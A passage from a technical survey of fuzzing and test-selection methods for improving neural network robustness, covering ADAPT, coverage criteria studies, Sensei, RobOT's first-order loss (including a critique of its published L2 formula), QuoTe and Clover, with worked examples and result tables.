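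4. It keeps an altered image if it covers something new and stays within a distance limit of the seed. ADAPT later alters the kept images in the same way.
5. When no kept images remain, it records what the strategy covered and tries the next one. After trying 100 strategies, it uses the records to create 100 new ones.

Suppose a strategy scores each neuron by adding 0.8 if it is in the last quarter of the layers, adding 0.3 if it has never been active, and subtracting 0.5 if it is in the most active tenth. Neurons with none of these properties score 0. A late neuron that has never been active scores 1.1, while one in the most active tenth scores 0.3, so the strategy ranks the inactive neuron higher.

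To create new strategies, ADAPT picks 50 parents from the latest 300 records. It starts with the smallest group of strategies that together cover as much as possible, then fills the remaining places with those that covered the most individually. In an example from the paper, strategy p₁ covers items 1 to 4 and p₆ covers items 5 and 6, so together they cover all six. If there are three places, the third also goes to p₁ because it covers the most on its own, and having two places makes p₁ more likely to become a parent.

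ADAPT then draws two parents at random and takes each of the 29 numbers from one or the other. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clips values to the range from −1 to 1. The noise lets the search try strategies that no mixture of the parents would produce.

Lee and colleagues tested ADAPT on two small digit-recognition networks and two large ImageNet networks, with ten minutes per seed for the small networks and an hour for the large ones. ADAPT reached higher coverage than the other tools in every setting. On VGG-19, one of the large networks, it covered 67.8% of the neurons, compared with 49.5% for the next best tool.

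The strategies ADAPT learned also contradict some of DLFuzz's rules. On the digit networks, ADAPT came to avoid frequently active neurons, which one DLFuzz rule selects. That rule can produce many nearly identical failures. In the VGG-19 runs with top-k coverage, it found an average of 5,092 failures per seed, but only six combinations of seed and wrong label, from five of the ten seeds. ADAPT found fewer failures, an average of 3,323 per seed, but 300 combinations from all ten seeds. Lee and colleagues concluded that coverage is closely related to the variety of wrong labels but only weakly related to the number of failures.

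None of the paper's three research questions is about retraining, though variety could plausibly help with it. The update in step 3 is based only on increasing neuron outputs, so nothing in it pushes the image toward a mistake or a high loss.

### Studies of coverage and robustness, 2019–2020

Early papers on coverage often judged retraining by accuracy instead of robustness. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019), for example, used neuron coverage to guide a fuzzer that alters images with a generative network. Its main example of improvement after retraining is a VGG-16 network whose accuracy rose from 86.72% to 97.25%, which doesn't show whether the network could resist an attack.

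Dong, Liu and colleagues examined robustness directly in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with FGSM, with JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, and with C&W, which searches for a very small alteration that still changes the label. They then retrained each network separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, producing 75 more networks. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

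They compared eight coverage criteria with two measures of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how much an image can change before the network's label might change, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so lower is better. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank every pair of networks in the same order, −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

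Neuron coverage on the standard test images correlated weakly and negatively with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29) and had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Only one criterion correlated positively with robustness, weakly and only on CIFAR-10. These figures compare different networks on the same images, so they don't show an engineer which images will improve a particular network.

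A second analysis by Dong and colleagues comes closer to that question by comparing how much the attack images raised coverage with how much retraining on them improved robustness. The only significant correlation, between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10, was negative. However, the networks differed in design and the retraining images came from different attacks, and either difference could hide a modest effect of coverage. A cleaner experiment would retrain the same network on high-coverage and low-coverage suites of equal size, made in the same way.

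Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage by adding a term to the C&W and PGD attacks that rewards more even activity among a layer's neurons. They tried seven weights for this term, from 0 to 100,000, and produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they correlated neuron coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

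Researchers who added a neuron coverage term to adversarial attacks concluded that raising coverage makes it harder to build an effective test suite. As the term's weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. But the term competes with the attack's aim of fooling the network, so some of this fall would probably occur with any competing aim. For activation thresholds above 0, the correlations between coverage and failures averaged between −0.08 and 0.09. These figures fit the view that coverage is unrelated to failures better than the view that it is harmful.

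Raising neuron coverage can produce a test suite skewed toward one label. In one experiment, researchers took 300 handwritten digits, 30 from each class, that the network had classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of them as eights. Images of eights already activate more neurons than most other digits, so the search could raise coverage by pushing other digits toward that class. Retraining on such a suite would mostly correct one kind of mistake. The evidence that coverage skews labels more generally is weaker, because the average correlation between coverage and an even spread of labels was slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold.

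The images may also be poor training data. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the label. No driver could work out the angle from a white image, so retraining on it would teach the network nothing useful about driving.

Yan and colleagues retrained eight networks, across three data sets, on test cases with different levels of coverage. They generated the test cases with several coverage-guided methods, including those of DeepXplore and DeepHunter, and with C&W and PGD. Higher coverage did not consistently lead to higher accuracy on adversarial examples. The coverage-guided methods also usually made larger and more visible changes to the images.

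Retraining on coverage-guided test cases helped against alterations made by the same method but not against PGD, while adversarial training with PGD helped against PGD but not against the coverage-guided methods. An obvious explanation is that the two approaches alter images differently, since DeepHunter can blur or rotate an image while PGD adjusts each pixel within a small limit.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended this work and confirmed that gradient-based methods did better than coverage-driven ones. Adversarial retraining also did not fix the failures found through coverage, even when they restricted the coverage-driven search to differentiable alterations, which gradient attacks can also use. The difference in alterations is therefore unlikely to fully explain why retraining did not fix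 these failures.

### Retraining on test cases from three tools

The RobOT experiments compared DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT by how much retraining on their test cases improved robustness. For each of four data sets, Wang and colleagues generated a separate pool of test cases with each tool, retrained on part of each pool, and measured robust accuracy on 10,000 FGSM and 10,000 PGD images. The mean gain was 53.39 points for ADAPT, 48.36 for DeepXplore and 31.18 for DLFuzz.

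Retraining on coverage-guided test cases can make a network more robust, even to attacks that the fuzzer didn't use. Coverage may not be the reason, because retraining on almost any reasonable set of correctly labelled failures might help. The ranking of the tools is also hard to interpret. Each suite was a percentage of its tool's pool, so a tool that generated more test cases could supply a larger suite.

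ADAPT's learning may explain little of its lead. ADAPT had only 10 seconds per seed, or 20 on CIFAR-10, whereas Lee and colleagues gave it ten minutes on similar digit networks. At the speed of their LeNet-5 runs, it would make about 590 alterations in 10 seconds. Trying 100 strategies takes at least 300 alterations, so if ADAPT started over with each seed, it would have had time to revise its strategies about once.

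On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, retraining on plain FGSM and PGD images often gave a larger gain than retraining on test cases from any of the three tools. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt the value of coverage-guided test cases for robustness. But the comparison favours FGSM and PGD, because the scoring images came from the same two attacks with the same settings.

In the reverse test, the networks retrained on attack images did much worse on test cases from the coverage tools. Their average accuracy was 18.64 points lower on DeepXplore's test cases than on attack images, 23.09 points lower on ADAPT's and 26.41 points lower on DLFuzz's. On CIFAR-10, they classified fewer than one in five of the tools' test cases correctly on average. Like the results of Yan and colleagues, this suggests that a network learns to resist the kinds of alteration used in its retraining. An engineer who expects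 several kinds may need test cases from more than one source, whether or not coverage is the best way to find them.

### Newer coverage criteria

Defenders of coverage can reasonably object that these studies mostly tested crude criteria. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that recent research found little correlation between the older criteria and test suite quality. Their alternative, NeuraL Coverage, treats each layer as a whole. It measures how much each neuron's output varies over the suite and how the outputs vary together, and it needs no threshold. In the four-neuron example, one suite might make A and B always rise and fall together, while another makes them vary independently. Both suites could have the same neuron coverage, but NeuraL Coverage can distinguish them.

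Other criteria try to identify the neurons that matter. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) trace the network's decisions back to the neurons that contribute most to them. They cluster these neurons' outputs and count how many combinations of clusters the test set reaches, so exciting a neuron that has little effect on the label does not raise the coverage score. They argue that this captures the variety of meaning in a test set and can help engineers build more robust systems. The criterion addresses the objection that neuron coverage counts every neuron equally, but it could still be a poor guide to which images will help in retraining.

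In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues link a dip in publications in 2021 to growing doubts about the existing coverage criteria, and the recovery from 2022 to new approaches. Some of these measure cause and effect between neurons, and others follow the paths that contribute most to a decision. Guo and colleagues describe coverage as a way to explore more of a network's behaviour, including parts that an attack aimed only at wrong labels might miss. But they still list the relationship between structural coverage and testing goals, including robustness, as an open challenge.

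## Generating test cases by loss

The loss is a more direct guide to a network's mistakes than coverage. Gradient attacks such as PGD already alter inputs to increase it. Among fuzzers, Sensei searches for the altered version of each training image with the highest loss, while RobOT uses the gradient of the loss to choose which test cases to retrain on.

### Sensei's genetic search

*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sensei, which was built to protect networks against the changes that a moving camera or different lighting would cause. Sensei can rotate an image by up to 30 degrees, shift it by up to 10% of its size, shear it, zoom in or out, or change its brightness and contrast. One network recognised a traffic sign but got it wrong after a rotation of only one degree.

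Gradient attacks do badly here, because the loss rises and falls unevenly as an image turns or shifts, and following the slope often leads to a minor peak. Sensei uses a genetic search, which runs while the network trains:

1. The network trains for one epoch on the original images.
2. For each image, Sensei draws up a small set of random recipes, such as "rotate by 10 degrees, shift by 2 pixels, shear by 0.05".
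3. It makes new recipes by changing one number in an old recipe, or by joining the start of one recipe to the end of another.
4. It applies each new recipe to the original image and measures the loss. The version with the highest loss replaces the image in the next epoch of training.
5. The recipes with the highest losses become the parents of the next set, and Sensei returns to step 3.

Each recipe starts from the original image, so the changes don't pile up from one epoch to the next. The training set also stays the same size.

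Gao and colleagues trained 15 networks on five data sets: GTSRB, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and IMDB (faces labelled by age and gender). They compared Sensei with ordinary training, with one random alteration per image in each epoch, and with "worst of ten", which tries ten random alterations and keeps the one with the highest loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the network labels every altered version correctly. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent. The second row leaves out the two IMDB networks.

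| Alterations allowed | Ordinary training | Random | Worst of ten | Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, shift, shear | 4.84 | 65.75 | 75.33 | 79.89 |
| All six kinds | 0.51 | 43.76 | 59.38 | 65.99 |

Sensei also tried ten versions of each image per epoch, so the last two columns differ only in how those versions are generated. With three kinds of alteration, picking the worst of ten random versions added 9.58 points to the random result, and the genetic search added another 4.56. With all six kinds, the same two steps added 15.62 and 6.61 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing by loss, even among just ten random versions.

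Trying more versions improved robust accuracy but made training slower. For one CIFAR-10 network, increasing the number from 3 to 10 raised robust accuracy from 61.68% to 67.90% and roughly tripled the training time. Increasing it to 30 added only another 2.2 points, and training took more than eight times as long as with 3.

The score may not have to be loss. When Gao and colleagues used neuron coverage instead, average robust accuracy over the five data sets fell only from 80.10% to 79.24%, and on SVHN coverage did slightly better than loss. This is surprising, given coverage's weak record elsewhere. Perhaps large rotations and shifts tend to raise both scores. But coverage took longer to compute and increased the training time by half.

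### Skipping images that already look robust

A variant called Sensei-SA saves time by skipping an image as long as the network looks robust around it, and resumes the search if that changes. Gao and colleagues tried two definitions of "robust". The first requires the network to label the image and its altered versions correctly. The second requires the loss on each of them to be at or below a threshold, normally 0.001, which means the network gives the correct label a probability of at least about 99.9%.

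Skipping by loss, the stricter definition, gave a robust accuracy of 69.40% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.35% when skipping by correct labels. The average difference over the five data sets was about 15 points. Images that the network labels correctly but with little confidence are evidently still worth training on, but a fuzzer that saves only failures discards them.

Compared with the full search, skipping by loss cut training time by 25% on average and lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points. On CIFAR-10, training took 120 minutes instead of 158. On IMDB it saved almost no time, because guessing a person's age is so hard that few images met the threshold.

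### Sensei compared with retraining

Gao and colleagues also compared Sensei with the usual approach of training a network first and retraining it afterwards. For each training image, they generated as many altered versions as Sensei would try over a full training run, kept the one with the highest loss, and retrained for five epochs. Sensei's robust accuracy was higher on every data set, by 10 to 27 points.

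The retrained network was trained on one fixed alteration of each image for five epochs, whereas Sensei's network could be trained on a different one in every epoch of a full training run. The comparison therefore doesn't show that failures are more useful early in training than late. It does suggest that one high-loss version per image, however carefully chosen, is a poor substitute for versions that change from epoch to epoch, since a network that has learned to recognize a sign tilted 30 degrees may still misclassify it at 10.

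Clean accuracy rose on four of the five data sets, which is plausible because mild rotations and shifts are a standard way to make networks more accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 92.77% to 89.53%, well beyond the usual limit of about 1%.

Sensei did less well in later tests. In a preliminary experiment for the Clover paper, Wang and colleagues ran the original Sensei tool on a LeNet-5 network for SVHN and found it 20 times slower than Clover. Training also failed to converge in their set-up. When they limited the drop in clean accuracy to 1%, Sensei improved robust accuracy about as much as random selection did. They attributed the difficulty to training on the highest-loss version of every image in every epoch.

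They give no figures for this experiment, and it may have been a hard test for Sensei. Their LeNet-5 had only about 137,000 weights, so it may have had little spare capacity for learning the worst versions of each image. In the rest of the paper, they measure robustness on FGSM and PGD images. If they scored Sensei in the same way, they were testing it on attacks it wasn't designed to resist. On two larger SVHN networks, Gao and colleagues had found that average clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

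*Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial case study, tested genetic augmentation on a company's own images of graphical user interfaces. The resulting classifier was more robust than those trained with two random methods. But the developers interviewed for the study stressed that any such technique must not slow down training, and Sensei's main weakness is that it does.

### First-order loss

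The RobOT experiments separate fuzzing from training, so they need a score that predicts how useful a finished test case will be. The simplest candidate is the loss, which Wang and colleagues call zero-order loss. It works for comparing test cases from the same seed but is less fair across seeds. For example, a fuzzer might easily reach a loss of 3 from a blurred picture of a ship, while no permitted change to a sharp picture raises the loss above 2, so ranking by loss would always favour the blurred picture.

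Wang and colleagues therefore wanted to know how close each test case had come to the highest loss available around its own seed. They adapted a measure from research on adversarial training and called it first-order loss, or FOL. Let x₀ be the seed, x′ the test case, B the epsilon-ball around the seed, and g the gradient of the loss at x′. Then:

FOL(x′) = max over x in B of ⟨x − x′, g⟩

The angle brackets mean we multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the products. If the loss were linear, moving from x′ to x would change it by ⟨x − x′, g⟩. FOL is therefore the largest further rise in loss that this linear approximation predicts anywhere in the ball. If FOL is zero, the approximation predicts no further rise, so the search has converged.

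To solve the maximisation, we can measure both points from the seed:

FOL(x′) = max over x in B of ⟨x − x₀, g⟩ − ⟨x′ − x₀, g⟩

The first term is the largest rise the slope allows for any move from the seed. The second is how much of that rise the test case has already gained by moving to x′.

Under the L-infinity distance, the best move changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its slope, as FGSM does. The first term is then ε times the sum of the absolute slopes:

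FOL(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x₀, g⟩

Under the L2 distance, the best move goes straight along the gradient for a distance of ε. The first term becomes ε times the gradient's length:

FOL(x′) = ε‖g‖₂ − ⟨x′ − x₀, g⟩

The RobOT paper has the L-infinity formula in full. Its L2 formula, however, is only ε‖g‖₂.

### The missing term in the L2 formula

The difference arises because the proof assumes that x − x′ is no longer than ε. But ε limits each point's distance from the seed, so two points in the same ball can be up to 2ε apart. The published formula is correct for a test case that is still at the seed or has moved at right angles to the gradient, but not in general.

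Take an image with only two pixels, a gradient of (0.3, −0.4) and an ε of 0.1. The gradient's length is 0.5, so the published formula gives 0.05 wherever the test case is. The full formula depends on the move already made:

| Move from the seed | Full formula | Published formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.06, −0.08), straight uphill | 0 | 0.05 |
| (−0.06, 0.08), straight downhill | 0.10 | 0.05 |

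The test case in the second row has reached the highest loss the limit allows on this slope, so it has converged as well as any test case could. But the published formula gives it the same score as the unchanged seed.

Since ε is the same for every test case, ranking by the published formula is the same as ranking by the steepness of the loss. The published score still gives some information about convergence, because the full value for any test case inside the ball lies between zero and twice the published value. A very low score therefore means that the slope predicts little further rise in the loss. A high score means only that the loss is steep at that point, and the test case could be at the best point in the ball or far from it.

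Even a full FOL value of zero doesn't guarantee a high loss. A seed that the network classifies correctly with near certainty usually has an almost flat loss around it, so its FOL is close to zero although its loss is close to the minimum. So it isn't generally true that a test case reaches the highest loss when its FOL is zero, as Wang and colleagues write. Their claim is more plausible for images that a strong attack has already moved towards higher loss.

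Their evidence is consistent with interpreting FOL as the steepness of the loss. For each data set, they attacked the original network and two versions retrained with 5% and 10% of the test cases. The more robust the network, the more closely the FOL values of the attack images clustered around zero, which they attribute to a robust network having a flatter loss. On CIFAR-10, PGD images also had lower FOL values than FGSM images. These results compare networks and attacks, so they don't show that a low or high FOL value makes an individual test case better for retraining.

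### KM-ST and BE-ST

RobOT has two selection rules, and neither simply takes the test cases with the lowest or highest FOL. The K-Multisection Strategy, or KM-ST, chooses n test cases as follows:

1. Compute the FOL of every test case in the pool.
2. Divide the range from the lowest value to the highest into k sections of equal width.
3. Draw n/k test cases at random from each section.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 test cases has FOL values between 0 and 1, and k is 4. The lowest section contains 8,000 test cases, the second 1,500, the third 400 and the highest 100. For a suite of n = 400, KM-ST selects 100 from each section, so a test case in the lowest section has a 1 in 80 chance of being selected, while every test case in the highest is selected. The published algorithm has no step for a section with fewer than n/k test cases. A suite of 500 would need 125 from each section, more than the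 highest section contains.

It matters that the sections have equal width, not equal numbers of test cases. In one passage of the Clover paper, Wang and colleagues describe KM-ST as dividing the sorted pool into equal sublists. If each sublist held 2,500 test cases, every test case would have the same chance of selection as in a plain random draw, and the only difference would be that the selection was guaranteed to spread across the sorted pool.

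The Bi-End Strategy, or BE-ST, sorts the pool by FOL and takes half the suite from each end. For the same suite of 400, it would choose the 200 test cases with the lowest FOL and the 200 with the highest. It is based on research suggesting that adversarial training benefits from a mixture of strong and weak examples. With the published L2 formula, though, BE-ST mixes test cases where the loss is flat with test cases where it is steep.

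### How FOL-Fuzz works

FOL-Fuzz generates test cases for the two ends that BE-ST selects from. Wang and colleagues didn't design a fuzzer for KM-ST, because nobody knows the range of FOL values before the test cases exist. FOL-Fuzz handles one seed at a time:

1. It starts a list that contains only the seed.
2. It takes an image x from the list, notes the network's label for it, c₁, and makes a working copy x′.
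3. It computes an objective for the copy: P(c₂) + … + P(cₖ) − P(c₁) + λ · FOL(x′). Here P(c₂) to P(cₖ) are the probabilities of the next most likely labels.
4. It computes the gradient of this objective for every pixel, multiplies it by a step size and a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and adds the result to x′.
5. It runs the network on the new x′ to get its label and measures how far x′ is from x.
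6. If x′ is within ε and its FOL is at least as high as the highest so far, it records the new maximum and adds x′ to the list. If the label has changed, it also saves x′ as a test case.
7. If x′ is within ε and its FOL is below a threshold ξ, it adds x′ to the list, and again saves it as a test case if the label has changed.
8. It repeats steps 3 to 7 until it has used up its attempts on x, then takes the next image from the list. When the list is empty, it moves on to the next seed.

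The experiments used k = 5, λ = 1, ξ = 10⁻¹⁸, a step size of 0.1 and a limit of three attempts. Suppose the five most likely labels have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. Without the FOL term, the objective is 0.29 − 0.70 = −0.41. If an alteration lowers the first probability to 0.40 and raises the other four to a total of 0.58, the objective rises to 0.18. The label changes when one of those four probabilities exceeds the first. The random factor in step 4 keeps the fuzzer from making the same alteration twice.

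FOL-Fuzz's objective always pushes FOL upward, so step 7 saves low-FOL images only when the search happens to produce them. Few failures are likely to have such a low FOL, because cross-entropy usually has a sizeable gradient where the network is confidently wrong, and the threshold of 10⁻¹⁸ is practically zero. Most of the test cases that FOL-Fuzz saves therefore probably have a high FOL, even though the method's theory treats a low FOL as the sign of a strong test case.

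Another problem is that steps 2 and 5 of the printed algorithm compare x′ with the image just taken from the list, which may itself be an altered version of the seed. After several rounds, an image could drift further than ε from the original. If the network already mislabels the image taken from the list, the fuzzer could even save a "failure" that the network labels correctly. This may be a mistake in the listing, since the accompanying text refers to the label of the original seed, which is the sensible comparison. A reimplementation of FOL-Fuzz could avoid both problems by comparing the distance and the label with those of the original seed.

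### RobOT's selection experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on LeNet-5 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and on ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. Besides the pools from the three coverage tools, they used a pool of FGSM and PGD images. They selected between 1% and 10% of the test cases from each pool with KM-ST, BE-ST or DeepGini, an older rule that prefers the test cases the network is least certain about. They then retrained a separate network on each selected suite.

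Robust accuracy rose steadily with the size of the suite under all three rules. The FOL rules did better than DeepGini in all but one case. Their average advantage ranged from 30.48% to 84.62% across the four kinds of pool, and the paper's headline figure is 50.65%. As worded, these figures are relative, so if DeepGini raised robust accuracy by 20 points, a 50% advantage would mean a gain of 30 points, not 70.

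Wang and colleagues also reported, for each selection rule, how well the networks retrained on attack images classified the failures found by the coverage tools. On average across the four data sets and three tools, the networks classified 45.6% of these images correctly with BE-ST, 43.0% with KM-ST and 34.1% with DeepGini. Both FOL rules beat DeepGini with every tool on every data set. BE-ST's lead over KM-ST was less consistent, and KM-ST did better on SVHN.

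So the FOL rules choose better suites than DeepGini, and the advantage holds for unfamiliar alterations too. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the losses of the chosen test cases, which were higher and more varied than those of DeepGini's choices. But the experiments did not include a randomly chosen suite, which would also contain a variety of losses. DeepGini may be a weak baseline, since it tends to pick test cases with low losses.

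### FOL-Fuzz and ADAPT

Wang and colleagues tested FOL-Fuzz itself by running it and ADAPT for 5, 10 and 20 minutes and retraining on all the test cases each one found. The table gives the robustness gains in percentage points, with FOL-Fuzz first and ADAPT second.

| Data set | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33.62 / 18.73 | 48.04 / 36.46 | 68.02 / 54.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40.75 / 6.74 | 53.88 / 14.94 | 69.03 / 27.24 |
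| SVHN | 24.25 / 21.30 | 30.42 / 27.52 | 39.99 / 34.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.62 / 17.03 | 22.07 / 18.12 | 27.36 / 20.54 |
| Mean | 29.31 / 15.95 | 38.60 / 24.26 | 51.10 / 34.17 |

FOL-Fuzz won every comparison, even though it found fewer test cases. In 20 minutes it found 13,667 on average, while ADAPT found 17,864. Its average gain after 10 minutes, from 6,712 test cases, was larger than ADAPT's after 20.

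The size of the advantage depends heavily on Fashion-MNIST. Without that data set, the difference in mean gain shrinks from 13.36 points to 6.48 at 5 minutes, and from 16.93 to 8.65 at 20 minutes. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the four, the difference is 1.59 points at 5 minutes and 6.82 at 20.

FOL may not be the reason for the advantage either. If ADAPT used its full time allowance for every seed, it got through only 120 seeds in 20 minutes, or 60 on CIFAR-10. Its 33,692 SVHN test cases would then have come from at most 120 seeds, an average of at least 280 per seed. FOL-Fuzz makes only a few attempts on each seed before moving on, so it probably reached many more seeds. Wang and colleagues observe that ADAPT generates many test cases around a single seed and that not all of them are useful.

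Data from the Clover paper support this explanation. In much longer runs on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that ADAPT's test cases came from 1,538 seeds and RobOT's from 5,702, although ADAPT had produced more test cases in total. The ratio between the two seed counts was similar or larger on the other three data sets.

FOL-Fuzz's objective gave it another advantage. It follows a gradient directly toward a wrong label, as FGSM and PGD do, and the images used for scoring came from those two attacks, whereas ADAPT's updates only increase neuron activations. Running FOL-Fuzz again with λ set to zero would have separated the effect of FOL from the effects of the label term and the wider range of seeds, but the published comparison doesn't include that run.

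The RobOT loop is supposed to repeat until the network is robust enough, so the fuzzer also has to work on networks that are already hardened. FOL-Fuzz is less convincing on these networks. In the Clover experiments, RobOT generated 45,833 test cases for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but only 18,834 for an adversarially trained one in the same time, while ADAPT's output rose from 61,417 to 87,590. Wang and colleagues attribute RobOT's drop to the limit of three attempts, which can end the search before the label has changed. They add that the fuzzer works through all the altered images on its list before starting the next seed, which can cause long delays. Each round of the loop may therefore yield fewer test cases, partly because the network has improved and partly because the fuzzer stops too early.

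### QuoTe

Chen and colleagues generalized RobOT into QuoTe, a framework that can target fairness as well as robustness. In fairness testing, a failure is usually a pair of records that differ only in a protected attribute but receive different decisions, such as two loan applications identical except for the applicant's sex. Retraining then aims to make the two decisions agree. The experiments covered tabular data as well as images, and QuoTe improved both robustness and fairness. Chen and colleagues also suggest applying QuoTe to text.

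For robustness, QuoTe still uses FOL both to choose test cases and to guide the fuzzer, and FOL again did better than existing techniques in both roles. The experiments also included randomly chosen suites, a comparison missing from the RobOT paper. Chen and colleagues, quoted by Wang and colleagues in the Clover paper, remark that random selection "performs surprisingly well in some cases" and comes close to KM-ST. The Clover experiments later found no clear difference between random selection and KM-ST, so the large advantage over DeepGini may owe little to FOL.

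## Generating test cases by agreement among nearby inputs or between models

A fuzzer can also judge a failure by whether something else fails in the same way. Clover checks randomly shifted copies of the test case, while a newer fuzzer, TwinFuzz, checks a second network.

### Contextual confidence

Given enough steps, an attack such as PGD can make a network almost certain of a wrong label, so the network's confidence does little to distinguish one test case from another. Wang and colleagues therefore score a test case by how the network labels the images around it. Contextual confidence, or CC, is the average probability that the network gives to the test case's wrong label on k randomly shifted copies:

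CC(t) = (1/k) · Σ P(v | t + Ωᵢ)

Here t is the test case, v is its wrong label, and each Ωᵢ is a random shift that changes every pixel value by at most δ. The experiments used 20 copies, a δ of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and an ε of 0.05. Computing CC takes 20 more runs of the network but no gradients.

In the paper's example, the network gives identical class probabilities to two test cases made from the same seed. On three shifted copies of one test case, the probabilities of the wrong label are 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, so its CC is their mean, 0.57. The other test case has a CC of 0.82, so Clover ranks it higher.

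The reason for this preference is that when two failing versions of a seed lie less than δ apart and receive similar probabilities, retraining on one will probably also correct the other. Including only one of them leaves room in the suite for a different failure. Checking every pair in a large pool would take too long, so CC serves as a faster substitute. Wang and colleagues treat a test case as representative of a whole region of failures if most of its random neighbours share its wrong label.

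This premise would be false if the network memorised the test case during retraining and kept mislabelling its neighbours. It would also mislead if the network learned more from low-CC failures, for example because they lie near the boundary between two classes and show where that boundary should move.

A high CC doesn't guarantee that the boundary is far away, either. A test case with a CC close to 1 could still be a tiny deliberate change away from the correct label, because random shifts change each pixel independently and most of their effects cancel out. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, a deliberate change moves the output about 96 times as far as a typical random shift with the same limit per pixel.

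Wang and colleagues found that CC fell after retraining, and that larger falls went with larger gains in robust accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 1.00. But each correlation appears to use only four suite sizes, and a larger suite would probably lower CC and raise robust accuracy whatever rule selected its test cases.

### How Clover makes test cases

RobOT and ADAPT work on each seed separately. Clover reuses what worked on one seed to alter others:

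1. It moves every seed one step along the gradient, much as FGSM does. If the network mislabels the result, Clover saves it as a test case.
2. For each seed, it records the change that produced the test case with the highest CC so far.
3. It groups seeds that share a correct label and whose best test cases share a wrong label. One group might contain all the cats that the network now labels as dogs.
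4. It takes a seed and adds together the seed's own best change, the best change of another seed in the group, and the gradient at the seed. It applies the total to the seed and clips the result to stay within ε.
5. It moves the new image along the gradient of the loss in five small steps, which first grow and then shrink.
6. It runs the network on the image. If the label is wrong, Clover saves the image and computes its CC. If this is the seed's highest CC so far, the change becomes the seed's new best.
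7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 with changes borrowed from other members of the group, then moves on to the next seed. Seeds that have produced more improvements receive more attempts.

Suppose Clover makes five attempts on a picture of a cat. The first two produce failures with increasing CC, so each becomes the starting point for the next attempt. The third produces a failure with a lower CC, so Clover saves it but starts the fourth attempt from the second result. The fourth image gets the correct label, so Clover discards it and starts the fifth attempt from the second result again.

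A seed can change groups during the run. If a new test case for a cat seed has a higher CC and the network labels it as a frog, the seed joins the other cats labeled as frogs and borrows from them instead.

With more classes, each seed has fewer others in its group to borrow from on average. Ten classes allow 90 combinations of correct and wrong label, so 18,000 seeds would give an average of 200 per group. CIFAR-100 allows 9,900 combinations, which would reduce the average to fewer than two. Some groups will be much larger than average because a network confuses similar classes more often. A seed with no others in its group reuses its own best change.

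### Choosing in layers

To choose the suite, Clover sorts each seed's test cases by CC and puts the highest from every seed in the first layer, the next highest in the second, and so on. It adds whole layers to the suite until one doesn't fit, then fills the remaining places with the test cases from that layer that have the highest CC.

Suppose a pool contains nine test cases from four seeds, and the suite has room for six:

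| Seed | CC of its test cases |
|---|---|
| Ship | 0.98, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 |
| Dog | 0.90, 0.60 |
| Frog | 0.70, 0.40 |
| Truck | 0.30 |

The first layer contains test cases with CC values of 0.98, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, and all four enter the suite. The second contains 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, and Clover fills the suite with the first two. Ranking the whole pool by CC would have selected all four ships, one dog and one frog. Layering includes the truck despite its low CC, because every seed contributes one test case before any contributes two.

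In the main experiments, Clover's pools covered far more seeds than the number of test cases in a suite. The suites therefore came entirely from the first layer, and the rule amounted to choosing the seeds whose best test cases had the highest CC. Layers would matter more for a large suite made from few seeds. Clover can also apply this rule to a pool that another tool generated.

### Clover's ablations

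Wang and colleagues ran Clover for five hours on each of four ordinary networks: VGG-16 for Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 for SVHN, ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-56 for CIFAR-100. They used 18,000 training images as seeds, retrained the networks on suites of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 test cases, and measured robust accuracy on 20,000 FGSM and PGD images made from the test set. They also tested versions of Clover with one part removed or replaced. The table gives the mean robustness gain across all networks and suite sizes.

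| Fuzzer | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Clover | 55.86 |
| Clover without borrowed changes | 51.34 |
| Clover with FOL instead of CC | 45.84 |
| RobOT | 35.77 |
| Clover preferring low CC | 34.65 |
| ADAPT | 33.12 |
| Clover with the Gini score instead of CC | 32.12 |

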